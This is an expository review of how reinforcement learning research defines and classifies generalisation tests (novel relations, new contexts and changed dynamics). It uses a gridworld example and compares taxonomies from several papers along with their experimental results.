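# Novel relations, new contexts and changed dynamics as separate tests of generalisation in reinforcement learning

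## Agents, environments and relations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. It has produced strong game players and robot controllers, but many of them do well in the environment where they learned and badly in one that is only slightly different. Research on generalisation measures how much of its skill an agent keeps after such a change, which depends on what has changed. A familiar task can appear in an unfamiliar setting. A task can require an arrangement of objects that no earlier task required. Or the agent's actions can have new results while the task and setting stay the same. These changes make different demands on an agent, but published work often reports them all simply as generalisation.

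### The agent and its environment

A small invented example introduces the terms used here. An agent stands in a walled square room, eight cells by eight, which also holds a ball and a box. It can turn, step forward one cell, pick up an object from the cell in front of it, and put the object down again. Each attempt at the task, called an episode, begins with a written instruction such as "put the ball left of the box", and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it does so before time runs out. "Left" means left on the map and in the same row, whichever way the agent faces. Real test environments are similar. *BabyAI* (2018), for instance, describes a platform whose instructions include "put a ball next to the blue door".

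The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple M = (S, A, R, T, p):

- S is the set of states. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment: the walls, the objects, the agent's position and heading, what it carries, and the instruction.
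- A is the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. This is the transition law, also called the dynamics.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition.
- p(s₀) is the distribution of starting states.

"Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. In the ball-and-box room, the transition law says that if the agent stands in column 3, faces right and steps forward, it arrives in column 4 with probability 1, unless something blocks the way.

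A policy, written π(a | s), is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Learning means searching for a policy that collects as much reward as possible on average. Most work also discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.82 if it is 20 steps away and about 0.61 if it is 50 steps away, so discounting favours shorter routes to the same reward.

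Often the agent cannot see the whole state. It may see only a few cells ahead, so its policy has to work from observations. The policy can also use memory of what the agent saw and did earlier in the episode, which becomes important once the agent leaves its training environment.

### Families of environments

A single MDP does not distinguish the room an agent trains in from a different room it is tested in. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak et al., 2015) makes this distinction possible by adding a set C of contexts. Each context c in C specifies an MDP with its own transition law, reward function and starting distribution, but the available states and actions are the same in every context. The resulting contextual MDP is a family of tasks indexed by context.

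Kirk and colleagues use a version in which the context is a hidden or visible part of the state. The context is sampled at the start of an episode, stays constant until the end, and determines everything about the task except the set of actions. Their recurring example is Procgen, a suite of video games with automatically generated levels, in which the context is the random seed that produces a level. For the ball-and-box room, we can use a more readable context, c = (ℓ, g, k), where ℓ is the layout of the room, g is the instruction and k is the number of cells the agent covers in one step.

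Whether the agent can observe c makes a large difference to what it can learn. Biedenkapp's *Contextual Intelligence* gives a minimal case with two contexts, two actions and a single state. The reward is 1 if the action and the context differ and 0 if they match. This is easy to learn if the agent can see the context, but otherwise it cannot tell which action is right, however long it trains. The three parts of c in the ball-and-box room also differ in whether the agent can observe them. The agent reads the instruction and sees the walls near it, but it can only find out the length of a step by taking one and seeing how far it moved.

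### Training, testing and adaptation

To test generalisation, an experimenter trains an agent on one set of contexts, C_train, and scores it on another, C_test. Procgen's usual protocol trains the agent for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels and then tests it on the full range of levels. Many studies also report the generalisation gap, which is the average return on the training contexts minus the average return on the test contexts. An agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of its training rooms and 60 per cent of the test rooms has a gap of 30 points. Kirk and colleagues point out that the gap can be misleading on its own, because a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

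Zero-shot transfer is performance in a test condition before the agent has learned anything from that condition. Adaptation is improvement through experience of that condition. The two are easy to separate when a study allows the agent no fine-tuning or adaptation period before scoring it, as Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) do in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*.

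Kirk and colleagues forbid further training on the test contexts, but they score a whole episode and let the policy use everything it has observed since the episode began. If the agent's first step carries it two cells, where every step in training carried it one, an agent with memory can notice this and plan the rest of its route accordingly. Its score for the episode still counts as zero-shot under their definition. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, call this adaptation even when the weights of the agent's neural network don't change. Their usage is more informative because it describes what the agent did. A one-episode score can therefore mix zero-shot generalisation with adaptation, so a reader needs to know whether the agent had a memory and how many attempts it got.

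### Relations and their instances

The instruction in the example concerns the relation between the ball and the box. Logic has precise terms for relations, which Nyberg and Johnson (2025) set out in describing *Vejde*, a system that learns policies from databases of facts. A predicate is a symbol for a property or a relation, and it has a fixed number of places, called its arity. For example, red(x) has one place and left-of(x, y) has two. When particular objects fill all the places, the result is a fact, such as left-of(ball, box).

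A relation is a predicate that takes two or more arguments, and an instance of a relation is one fact that uses it. For example, left-of is a relation, and "the ball is left of the box" and "the key is left of the door" are two instances of it. Ten objects form 90 ordered pairs, so left-of has 90 possible instances among them.

States can be described in the same way. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a state in relational reinforcement learning is the set of facts that are true of the current objects. The number of possible states grows very rapidly with the number of objects, so researchers in this field write policies with variables. In the ball-and-box room, part of such a policy might be to make left-of(x, y) true by picking up x, carrying it to y's row and putting it down on the left of y. This rule covers all 90 pairs but no other relation, so an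 agent that has it still needs more information before it can put one object above another.

A relation between objects can be part of a task's reward function or its transition law. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) presents a grid world that separates the two. A goal, which belongs to the reward function, tests a condition, such as whether one object is on the tile directly above another, and changes nothing. A rule, which belongs to the transition law, has the same sort of condition but acts on the world. When one object comes to lie above another, the rule removes one of them and turns the other into something new. "Opens", as in a key that opens a lock, belongs with the rules, because a snapshot of the room does not show which key opens which lock.

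A novel relation is one that no training task required the agent to recognise, produce or use. Even if the ball lay above the box at the start of a thousand training episodes, "above" is novel if no task depended on it. A relation is not novel if training required it under another name. An agent trained to "put the box below the ball" would already have learned to produce the arrangement that "put the ball above the box" describes, so only the word "above" would be new to it.

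An experiment by Nikulin and colleagues shows how a test can fall short of this standard. They trained agents to hold an object, stand next to one, or bring two objects together. They then tested the agents on the remaining types of goal, which include placing one object above or to the left of another. A large gap remained between training and test scores. But they withheld only goals, not rules, so some training tasks may have required an agent to put one object above another to trigger a rule. The simplest of their task sets doesn't have this problem, because its settings generate no rules. The measurement also wasn't zero-shot, because the agent had to work out its goal from reward rather than from an instruction, and the reported score covers 25 trials on each task.

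### Three tests for one agent

Suppose the agent in the eight-by-eight room has learned to follow "put the ball left of the box" and "put the ball right of the box". Training includes two instructions because an agent trained on only one could ignore the words and still succeed. The ball, the box and the agent start in random cells each time, and no training task uses "above" or "below". The experimenter now changes one thing at a time.

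| Condition | Room (ℓ) | Instruction (g) | Cells per step (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Square | Ball left of the box, or right of it | 1 |
| New context | L-shaped | Ball left of the box | 1 |
| Novel relation | Square | Ball above the box | 1 |
| Changed dynamics | Square | Ball left of the box | 2 |

In the L-shaped room, "left of" still means the same thing and a step still covers one cell, but the walls are in unfamiliar places, so a memorised route may run into one. Weltevrede and colleagues ran this kind of test in a grid of four connected rooms by moving the doorways to positions the agent had not seen in training.

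The transition law is the same here only if the state includes the walls. Someone who recorded only the agent's coordinates would find that a step to the right from column 5 succeeds in one room and fails in the other, and might conclude that the dynamics had changed. Wibowo and colleagues avoid this by treating a layout that stays fixed during an episode as part of the starting state. Published classifications differ in where they set these boundaries, so the choice has to be explicit.

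The instruction to put the ball above the box does not change the room or the effect of any action. To follow it, the agent must walk to the ball, lift it, carry it and put it down, all of which it has practised. Only the final arrangement that earns the reward is different, and the agent learns of it solely through the word "above", which no training task connected with anything.

On the altered floor, the goal and the room are familiar to the agent, but the same action in the same state has a different result. In training, a step to the right from column 3 led to column 4 with probability 1, whereas now it leads to column 5. Wibowo and colleagues use a similar case to show what counts as a change of dynamics. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule constantly change the scene but not the dynamics. The dynamics change if that rule is replaced with one that moves the obstacles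 two cells per step.

If every step on the altered floor covered exactly two cells, and failed whenever either cell was blocked, the agent could stand only in every second row and every second column. For half of the possible positions of the ball relative to the agent, the agent could never reach a cell next to the ball, and its failure would not be evidence of what it had learned. A sensible version lets the agent move one cell when only the nearer cell is free, and the experimenter checks that each test room can be solved. The floor should also look as it did in training. Changing its colour as well would make this a confounded test, in which a low score could come from either change.

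### Two uses of the word "context"

All three tests change the context parameter c. The first gives it a new ℓ, the second a new g and the third a new k. In contextual MDP terms, each test therefore puts the agent in an unseen context, so an author using those terms can accurately describe success on any one of them as generalisation to new contexts. Biedenkapp's examples of context are gravity, the placement of walls and the agent's current sub-task, which together cover dynamics, setting and task.

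In a narrower sense, a "new context" is an unfamiliar setting in which the relations and the transition law are the same as in training. Only the L-shaped room is a new context in this sense. The context parameter is broader, since it is a formal index that can encode any difference between two tasks.

New contexts and changed dynamics are most likely to be confused when a context is identified only by a random seed. In their survey, Kirk and colleagues list Alchemy, a three-dimensional game with generated levels, as varying in dynamics, reward and starting state, all controlled by a seed. Testing an agent on new seeds in Alchemy is formally a test on unseen contexts, but the seed number alone doesn't show which of the three has changed.

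## How researchers classify what has changed

Researchers have classified the changes an agent can meet in three main ways. The first is by the mechanism that changed, such as the transition law or the reward. The second is by what the change is about, such as an object, a relation or a goal. The third is by how the change affects the agent's policy, including which of the policy's inputs differ and whether the agent has to act differently. The category of each ball-and-box test depends on which classification is used, and sometimes on how someone describes the test.

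### By the mechanism that changed

Kirk and colleagues distinguish four types of variation. State variation changes the distribution of starting states, dynamics variation changes the transition function, observation variation changes the function that turns a state into what the agent perceives, and reward variation changes the reward function. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 42 varied the state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Most varied more than one. Only one varied the dynamics alone, and none varied the reward alone. Kirk and colleagues attribute this largely to engineering effort. It is easier to rearrange or redraw objects than to build a simulator with adjustable physics, and a designer who varies the reward also has to indicate the goal to the agent.

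In these terms, the L-shaped room is state variation and the two-cell step is dynamics variation. The instruction to put the ball above the box is reward variation, because it changes which final arrangement earns the reward.

Wibowo and colleagues derive a similar list from the probability of everything that happens in one step. The environment is in state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, the environment moves to state s′, and the agent receives a reward r. The chain rule of probability splits the joint distribution of these five variables into five factors, each conditional on all the variables before it. Two factors then become simpler. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so o drops out of the transition factor. The reward depends only on s, a and s′, so o drops out there too. This leaves

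p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor corresponds to one component that can change:

- p(s) is the initial-state distribution, which sets where the walls, the objects and the agent are when an episode begins.
- p(o | s) is the observation mechanism, for example a camera and its angle.
- p(a | s, o) is the policy implementation, meaning the way a machine turns the learned policy into actions.
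- p(s′ | s, a) is the transition dynamics.
- p(r | s, a, s′) is the reward mechanism.

Only the first state of an episode can change independently of the transitions, because every later state results from the transition before it. If an agent begins to move two cells per step, it will pass through the room differently than it did in training, but this results from the changed transitions and does not count as a second change.

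Kirk and colleagues' list omits the policy implementation. It changes, for example, when an engineer stores the policy's numbers at lower precision and the rounding alters which action the agent selects. Learning also alters the agent's actions, but Wibowo and colleagues don't count that as a shift, because it updates the policy's parameters without changing the implementation that executes them.

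A component can change without the agent being able to notice at first. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but its camera shows a mirror image, so it still sees "left" at the start 70 per cent of the time. Both the initial-state distribution and the observation mechanism have changed, but the agent can find this out only by moving and seeing its movements reversed.

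Wibowo and colleagues also separate what changes from when it changes. A change can come between training and evaluation, which researchers usually call out-of-distribution generalisation, or during ongoing interaction, which they call non-stationarity. Both can also happen together. All the ball-and-box tests change something between training and evaluation. If the floor altered halfway through training and the agent went on learning, the changed component would still be the transition dynamics, but the regime would be non-stationary. A reader told only that an agent copes with "out-of-distribution conditions" therefore knows when the change happened but not what changed.

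Researchers can still assign the same change to different components. For self-driving cars, Kirk and colleagues attribute differences in weather and lighting to the observation function. Wibowo and colleagues assign the weather and lighting settings of CARLA, a driving simulator, to the initial state, because they count any appearance that stays fixed for a whole episode as part of the state. Researchers also disagree about noise in a robot's motors. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, put uncertain actions and uncertain transitions in separate categories. Wibowo and colleagues assign motor noise to the transitions, because in their notation *a* is the action before noise is added.

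A change to the ball-and-box instruction is open to the same kind of dispute. The state, as defined earlier, includes the instruction, so one reward rule can cover every instruction, giving 1 when the arrangement matches the instruction in the state. Replacing "left of" with "above" then changes the starting state but not the reward mechanism. If the instruction is instead treated as a task label outside the state, the same replacement changes the reward mechanism, even though the agent faces the same problem.

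Step length can also be treated as part of either the state or the dynamics. Here the state includes the walls and the instruction but not step length, so a two-cell step counts as changed dynamics. If the state included step length, a two-cell step would be a new starting state under the same transition law. Any claim that the dynamics have or haven't changed therefore depends on what the state is defined to include.

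### By what the change is about

SAIL-ON (Science of AI and Learning for Open-world Novelty) is a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. It funded work on agents that can detect and cope with unexpected changes, which its researchers call novelties. A working group in the programme sorted novelties into eight levels. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) reproduces the January 2022 wording of these levels, which the table condenses.

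| Level | What the novelty concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. Objects | A thing that has no goals |
| 2. Agents | Another agent, which has goals |
| 3. Actions | Goal-directed behaviour of another agent |
| 4. Relations | A static property of the relationship between several entities |
| 5. Interactions | A dynamic property of behaviour that affects several entities |
| 6. Environments | Something that may affect the whole task space and belongs to no particular entity |
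| 7. Goals | The purpose of another agent's behaviour |
| 8. Events | Changes of state that do not come from any agent's deliberate action |

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) gives a version in which level 6 is called "Rules" and covers global constraints on all entities. The numbers do not rank the levels by difficulty in either version.

Chadwick and colleagues illustrate the levels with a simulated mission in which an AI agent controls a fighter jet that has to destroy an ammunition store and evade missile launchers. It is a relation novelty if a launcher starts closer to a place the jet must not fire on, such as a town. A launcher that moves towards the jet during the mission is an interaction novelty, because the relationship between the two changes as they act. The same list also gives a launcher that becomes mobile as an example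 of level 3. Chadwick and colleagues accept that some novelties fit several levels, and they assign each one to the level that fits best.

Level 4 also covers much more than novel relations in the sense used here. An agent that already takes account of its distance from towns needs no new concept when a launcher starts nearer to a town, because only that instance of the relation is new.

Groups in SAIL-ON applied the informal definitions differently, so Molineaux and colleagues tried to replace them with formal ones. Their description of an environment, written in a logical language, has two parts. The domain contains the dynamics, including each action's preconditions and effects. The scenario generator draws the starting states and specifies how to score performance. A novelty is a sequence of edits to this description, and each level has a yes-or-no test of those edits.

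For relation novelty, the edits must involve a static fact about at least two entities, meaning one that actions, events and processes do not change. The edits can create such a fact, change its initial distribution, or make it a condition for something to happen. The fact must also affect the dynamics or the score. Molineaux and colleagues give an example from a simulated world of carts and blocks, where the edits set a minimum distance between each cart and each block and forbid any push that would bring them closer than that.

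Interaction novelty requires the fact to be among the effects of an action. For example, an agent gains the ability to switch to a nearby cart. Which agent controls which cart was previously fixed, but the agent can now change it.

The formal tests give some odd results in the ball-and-box room. "Above" seems an obvious example of relation novelty (level 4), yet it fails that test if the description lists it among the effects of the agent putting the ball down, because this makes the relation dynamic. If the experimenter introduces the new task by replacing the formula that scores performance, the task passes the test for goal novelty instead, even though the informal version of that level is mainly about the goals of other agents.

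The level assigned to the two-cell step depends even more on how the experimenter represents it. The change belongs to level 6 if step length is a global property of the floor, and to level 2 if it is an attribute of the agent. If the experimenter only rewrites the effect of "step forward" on the agent's own column, the change fits none of the eight levels, because the test for action novelty excludes the agent's own actions and the test for interaction novelty requires a fact about two entities.

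The L-shaped room is most naturally a level 1 novelty, since a new distribution of where objects start counts under the formal test for objects. The informal guidance excludes new examples of a familiar type of object, so under it the extra walls might not count as a novelty at all. Starting positions are also classified inconsistently. Molineaux and colleagues give carts that always start close to a block as an example of object novelty, whereas Chadwick and colleagues' launcher near a town is an example of relation novelty.

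Molineaux and colleagues concede that a person's choices in describing an environment can change the level of a novelty. They add that an agent with its own learned description might place the same change at a different level. Their formal tests make a classification repeatable once everyone has agreed on a description, but they don't supply that description.

### By what the policy receives and has to do

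Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, avoid some of this trouble by starting from the policy. Their taxonomy, ★-Gen, is for robots that receive camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The robots they tested learned by imitating demonstrations, not from reward, but the definitions apply to any policy with these inputs and outputs.

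Gao and colleagues take a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and change one thing about it. The change is visual if the distribution of initial images differs, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. A change can be one, two or all three of these, which gives seven categories. Within these categories, they distinguish 22 narrower axes. A differently coloured table is a visual change only. Shortening "pick up the carrot" to "pick up carrot" is semantic only. Moving the carrot is visual and behavioural, because the robot sees it in a new place and has to reach there.

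The L-shaped room is a visual and behavioural change if the new walls force the agent to take another route, and only a visual change if they don't. The instruction with "above" is a semantic and behavioural change. The two-cell step is only a behavioural change, like Gao and colleagues' examples of hidden friction and hidden mass. This test is hard because, as the label implies, nothing the agent sees or reads at the start reveals the change.

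In ★-Gen, Gao and colleagues also use separate axes for spatial relations that identify an object and those the robot must produce. Changing "pick up carrot" to "pick up object in sink" leaves the required movement the same, but the robot must recognise which object is in the sink. Changing "put carrot on plate" to "put carrot in sink" requires the robot to produce a different arrangement. The distinction is useful because an agent could plausibly manage one kind of change and fail the other.

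But the categories describe how a test differs from a base task, not from everything the agent has learned. In the benchmark that Gao and colleagues built around a toy kitchen sink, the axis for new spatial goals tests understanding of "in". The models had trained on demonstrations of four base tasks, including "put plate in sink", so "in" was not a novel relation by the definition used here. At most, the robot met new instances of it.

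It is also unclear how well the categories group similar difficulties together. The average correlation across the models was 0.84 between scores on different visual axes, but −0.07 between scores on different semantic axes. The main comparison covered only three models.

### A relation has no component of its own

The next table places the three tests in each classification, using the most natural description of each test where several are possible.

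| Test | Kirk and colleagues | Wibowo and colleagues | SAIL-ON | ★-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-shaped room | State | Initial state | Objects (1), or no novelty | Visual and behavioural |
| Ball above the box | Reward | Reward, or initial state if the state includes the instruction | Relations (4) or goals (7) | Semantic and behavioural |
| Two cells per step | Dynamics | Transition dynamics | Environments (6) | Behavioural |

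An experimenter could introduce a novel relation without changing the goal, leaving the instruction as "put the ball left of the box". In the second row, the novel relation looks like a kind of reward change only because that test introduces it through the goal.

Suppose the box is open at the top and could always hold a ball, and that lifting the box leaves its contents on the floor. In training, the box always starts empty and the agent can put objects down only in empty cells, so it never encounters a ball inside a box. In the test, the ball starts inside, and the agent has to recognise this and lift the box first. "Inside" is a novel relation because no training task required it. Only the initial-state distribution has changed, while the transition law and the reward have stayed the same.

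Now suppose that the ball and the box start in random separate cells, as in training, but the experimenter adds a rule that the agent cannot lift the ball while the ball is directly above the box. When it is there, the agent has to move the box first. The ball was sometimes above the box during training too, but that didn't affect whether the agent could lift it. The new rule therefore introduces a novel relation through the transition dynamics.

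Molineaux and colleagues' formal test for level 4 also covers more than one component, because it accepts edits to the starting distribution as well as to the conditions for an action. The informal version of level 4 is even broader. Chadwick and colleagues include a broken sensor that no longer sends data to the jet, which looks like a change to the observation mechanism when classified by component.

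Very different changes can also fall under a single component. The initial-state distribution covers the L-shaped room, a repainted wall and the ball inside the box. The reward mechanism covers the instruction with "above", at least when the instruction lies outside the state, but it also covers changes that involve no new relation. In one of their Gridworld experiments, Wibowo and colleagues cut the penalty for hitting an obstacle from 10 to 1 and raised the penalty for each move from 0.0001 to 0.1. The agent's destination did not change, and neither did anything it needed to know about how objects are related.

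Classifying changes by component therefore can't replace classifying them by content. An agent that coped with a new initial-state distribution may have dealt with an unfamiliar relation or only with unfamiliar walls. Both cases meet the mathematical condition for a shift, which is that the joint distribution before the change differs from the one after it.

A classification by content has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't record how the agent could learn of the change. "Novel relation" accurately describes all three tests, but the agent learns of the change differently in each. It can see that the ball is inside the box, and it can read the word "above", but it can discover the new lifting rule only by trying to lift the ball and failing. An agent without memory might then repeat the failed action until time runs out, which would provide little evidence about its ability to handle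 relations.

The lifting rule also shows that changing one component at a time is not enough to isolate one kind of change. The experimenter has altered only the transition dynamics, but the agent faces both a novel relation and changed dynamics, so the test is confounded.

Molineaux and colleagues also acknowledge that their language cannot express what an agent is able to observe, so it cannot describe a robot that loses its satellite positioning. They define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any particular agent has experienced. This lets researchers compare several agents on the same change, which is difficult if novelty depends on each agent's history. But under this definition, an agent that used "above" throughout training and an agent that never needed it face the same novelty. Wibowo and colleagues' components and Gao and colleagues' categories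 don't separate these two agents either. To establish that a relation is novel for an agent, an experimenter has to check what the training tasks required.

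## New contexts: familiar rules in an unfamiliar setting

A new context is an unfamiliar setting in which the relations, the transition law and what the agent is rewarded for are the same as in training. The setting can include new objects, though applying a trained relation to them raises separate questions.

When the agent first enters the L-shaped room, its experience does not establish that the rules are the same. That experience fits many possible laws, including one in which walls block movement only in square rooms. The experimenter knows which law is true, but the agent has to extend what it learned to states it has never visited. The difficulty depends partly on how the new setting relates to the training settings.

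### Between, beyond and in new combinations

Suppose the experimenter varies the size of the ball-and-box room and the number of fixed obstacles in it. Training uses empty 8 × 8 rooms, empty 12 × 12 rooms and 8 × 8 rooms with six obstacles. The experimenter holds out all other combinations of size and obstacle number for testing.

| Obstacles | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 | 12 × 12 | 14 × 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
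| 0 | **Trained** | Interpolation | **Trained** | Extrapolation |
| 3 | Interpolation | Combination and interpolation | Combination and interpolation | Extrapolation |
| 6 | **Trained** | Combination and interpolation | Combination | Extrapolation |
| 9 | Extrapolation | Extrapolation | Extrapolation | Extrapolation in both |

In interpolation, a value lies between trained values, as in the empty 10 × 10 room. In extrapolation, at least one value lies outside the trained range. A combination pairs values that never appeared together in training. The 12 × 12 room with six obstacles is the pure case, because the agent has trained on both values, but only separately.

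New combinations can be hard because the agent may have learned habits that suit only the pairings it saw in training. Obstacles occurred only in small rooms, so the agent might have learned to follow the outer wall whenever it sees an obstacle. That works in an 8 × 8 room but may take too long in a 12 × 12 room. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn that two factors are independent if it never sees them vary independently. They also expect a wider range of training values to help the agent extrapolate to values outside that range.

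Their definition of combination needs a small correction. It uses the convex hull of the training settings, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In the grid above, the hull is a triangle with the three trained cells at its corners, and it leaves out the 12 × 12 room with six obstacles. But their own example, which varies friction and gravity, counts this kind of corner as a combination. The grid follows the example and uses the full rectangle of trained ranges.

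The labels also depend on how the experimenter measures the setting. Nine obstacles in a 14 × 14 room is an extrapolation in both size and number. But the obstacles cover only 4.6 per cent of the floor, between the trained values of 0 and 9.4 per cent. If the agent's performance depends on the density of obstacles rather than their number, only the room's size is outside its experience.

Some features have no scale. An L-shaped room is not between two square rooms or beyond them, and a random seed has no meaningful position relative to other seeds. This limited Procgen, the suite of generated games whose 200-level protocol became a common test, because its users could choose how many levels to train on but not which features of the test levels would be unfamiliar. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) add in *KAGE-Bench* that a gap between training and test scores on Procgen combines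 the effects of changes in appearance and changes in the composition of the scene. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that combine generated levels with features the experimenter can set.

### States the agent could have visited

Tests also differ in whether the agent could have reached their states during training. Weltevrede and colleagues call a state reachable if some sequence of actions from a training start has a non-zero probability of leading there. If every training episode starts with the ball in a corner, a test that starts with the ball in the middle of the same room is reachable, because the agent could have carried the ball there. The L-shaped room is unreachable because no action moves a wall. All the held-out cells in the grid above are unreachable too, even the interpolations, because the agent can't enlarge the room or change the number of obstacles.

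For reachable tests, the benefit of exploration follows almost directly from the definition. Any state the agent can get to from a reachable state is itself reachable, so a test that starts in the reachable set stays there, and a policy that acts optimally in every reachable state will act optimally throughout the test. Ordinary training doesn't aim for such a policy. Once the agent has found a good route from each training start, it has little reason to learn what to do in other states, even though a test may start in one of them. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) concede in *Explore-Go* that "generalisation" may be the wrong word for success here, since a policy that had memorised the whole reachable set would also get a perfect score.

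This argument gives no guarantee for unreachable tests, because the agent can act perfectly in every reachable state and still fail in a room it could never have entered. *Explore-Go* explains why exploration might help anyway, using a small example in which the agent has to reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid. Each of the four training tasks has a different starting arm and background colour. Along the best routes, the colour perfectly predicts the right action, so the agent can do well in training by learning rules such as "if the background is blue, go down". It then has no rule to apply when the background is a new colour.

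The grid also has links between the ends of neighbouring arms. An agent that explores these links will see each colour in every arm, and the correct action differs between arms. Colour then no longer predicts the correct action, so the agent has to use its position instead, which still works against a new background. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) develops this explanation. The extra states work like augmented data, which are copies of training examples with an irrelevant detail changed but the same correct answer. The paper also points out that the learning targets for these extra states can be inaccurate.

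Weltevrede and colleagues measured how exploration affected scores on reachable and unreachable tests in their grid of four connected rooms, each three cells by three. They trained agents from 40 fixed starts using a deep Q-network, which learns from stored experience to estimate each action's future reward. They varied how long the agents kept taking many random actions, from the first 50,000 steps of training to all 500,000. The reachable test changed only the agent's position and heading, while the unreachable test also moved the doorways to an arrangement not used in training. Across 100 repetitions, longer exploration improved scores on both tests and had little effect on training scores.

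To find where in the network the improvement came from, they then froze the early layers, reset the later ones and retrained these on a narrow dataset of near-optimal routes. The retrained agents recovered most of the original difference in test performance, which suggests that exploration had improved the network's internal representation of the rooms. The evidence comes from one small environment, and the unfamiliar doorways came from the same generator as the training ones, so it does not cover other kinds of layout.

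In the *Explore-Go* method, each episode begins with a random number of exploratory steps, and the agent then starts its task from wherever it ends up. In the cross-shaped grid, agents trained this way learned more slowly than agents trained only with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, but did significantly better against new background colours. On Procgen's 16 games, test scores appeared higher in three and slightly lower in two, with no significant difference in the other 11. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that the exploratory steps did not produce varied enough starting points. The three games that seemed to benefit all have objects that move on their own, so the scene changes even if the agent barely moves. With only five repetitions per game, these small differences are weak evidence in either direction.

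### Changing only what the agent sees

The coloured backgrounds in the cross-shaped grid are a new context in which only appearance changes. Cherepanov and colleagues built a benchmark around such changes. Their agent plays a side-scrolling platform game and chooses each action from a single image, without memory. The experimenter can change the background, for instance, without changing the physics or the rewards.

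A short derivation shows why a drop in score must then come from the agent's response to the images. Let O_ξ(o | s) be the probability that visual setting ξ turns state s into image o, and let π(a | o) be the policy. The probability that the agent takes action a in state s is then

π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o O_ξ(o | s) π(a | o)

Suppose the agent stands at the edge of a gap. It jumps with probability 0.9 against a black background, but with probability 0.2 against a purple one. Its network weights are the same, but it behaves in that state as if its policy had been replaced with a worse one. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that the agent's expected return under visual setting ξ equals the return in the underlying game of π_ξ, the policy it in effect follows under that setting. The difference in expected return between two visual settings is therefore the difference in return between two such policies.

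PPO agents trained for 25 million steps on each of 34 pairs of settings, with ten repetitions per pair. The two settings in a pair differ in one visual parameter. An episode counts as a success if the agent covers nearly the full length of the course.

| What changed | Pairs | Success, training setting | Success, test setting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% |
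| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% |
| Colour of the level layout | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% |
| Distracting figures | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% |
| Appearance of the agent's character | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% |

The agents often kept moving even when they failed. With changed filters, the distance they covered fell by only 11.7 per cent on average, while their success rate fell by 86.8 per cent. A policy that always presses "right" and "jump" without using the image succeeds in 59 per cent of episodes, although its return is far worse because the game penalises jumping. Agents facing unfamiliar filters or lighting therefore reached the end much less often than this policy.

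Training on several background colours made a large difference. Agents trained on a black background lost 98.9 per cent of their success rate when tested on purple, lime and indigo ones, while agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost 18.8 per cent. Variety is not the whole explanation, because agents trained on a single photographic background lost only 9.6 per cent when tested on a different one. Plain black may be a poor background to learn from.

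Cherepanov and colleagues chose the 34 pairs after a pilot study with the same kind of agent and deliberately included both mild and severe cases, so these averages do not show how much harm a typical visual change does. They also recorded each agent's best score at any point in training, separately for each setting. This makes the test scores optimistic, because choosing the best moment to stop would require already knowing the test results.

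### New layouts for agents that plan

A new layout is harder for an agent than a new background because the agent may need to take a different route. An agent that has learned only which action goes with which picture may not find that route. An agent that plans may have an advantage, since it can use a learned model to predict the outcome of each action and compare them. Stepping onto lava has the same effect wherever the lava lies, so a model that has learned this rule should still be useful in a new layout.

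*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) tests this idea in a grid world where the agent has to cross a field of lava. The agent and the goal start at opposite edges, and stepping on lava ends the episode. A generator places the lava according to a difficulty setting and always leaves at least one safe route. The agent sees the whole grid from above, so it doesn't need to discover the layout as it goes.

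Zhao trained the first agents only on layouts they crossed between the left and right edges, and tested them only on layouts they crossed between the top and bottom, at difficulties from 0.25 to 0.55. Later agents trained only at a difficulty of 0.4 and were tested at 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. All these tests are unreachable because the agent cannot move lava. For the later agents, the tests are also extrapolations, even those below 0.4, because training covered a single difficulty.

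The first agents plan by selecting the few objects most relevant to the current decision and predicting changes only to those. Zhao reports that this significantly improved performance outside the training tasks. The thesis also describes a problem with some planning agents, which generate an imagined state and then try to reach it. In certain layouts that state is impossible to reach, for example because lava surrounds the cell. Most of the agents in the study pursued such targets without checking whether they were reachable. Adding a learned feasibility check improved several kinds of planning agent.

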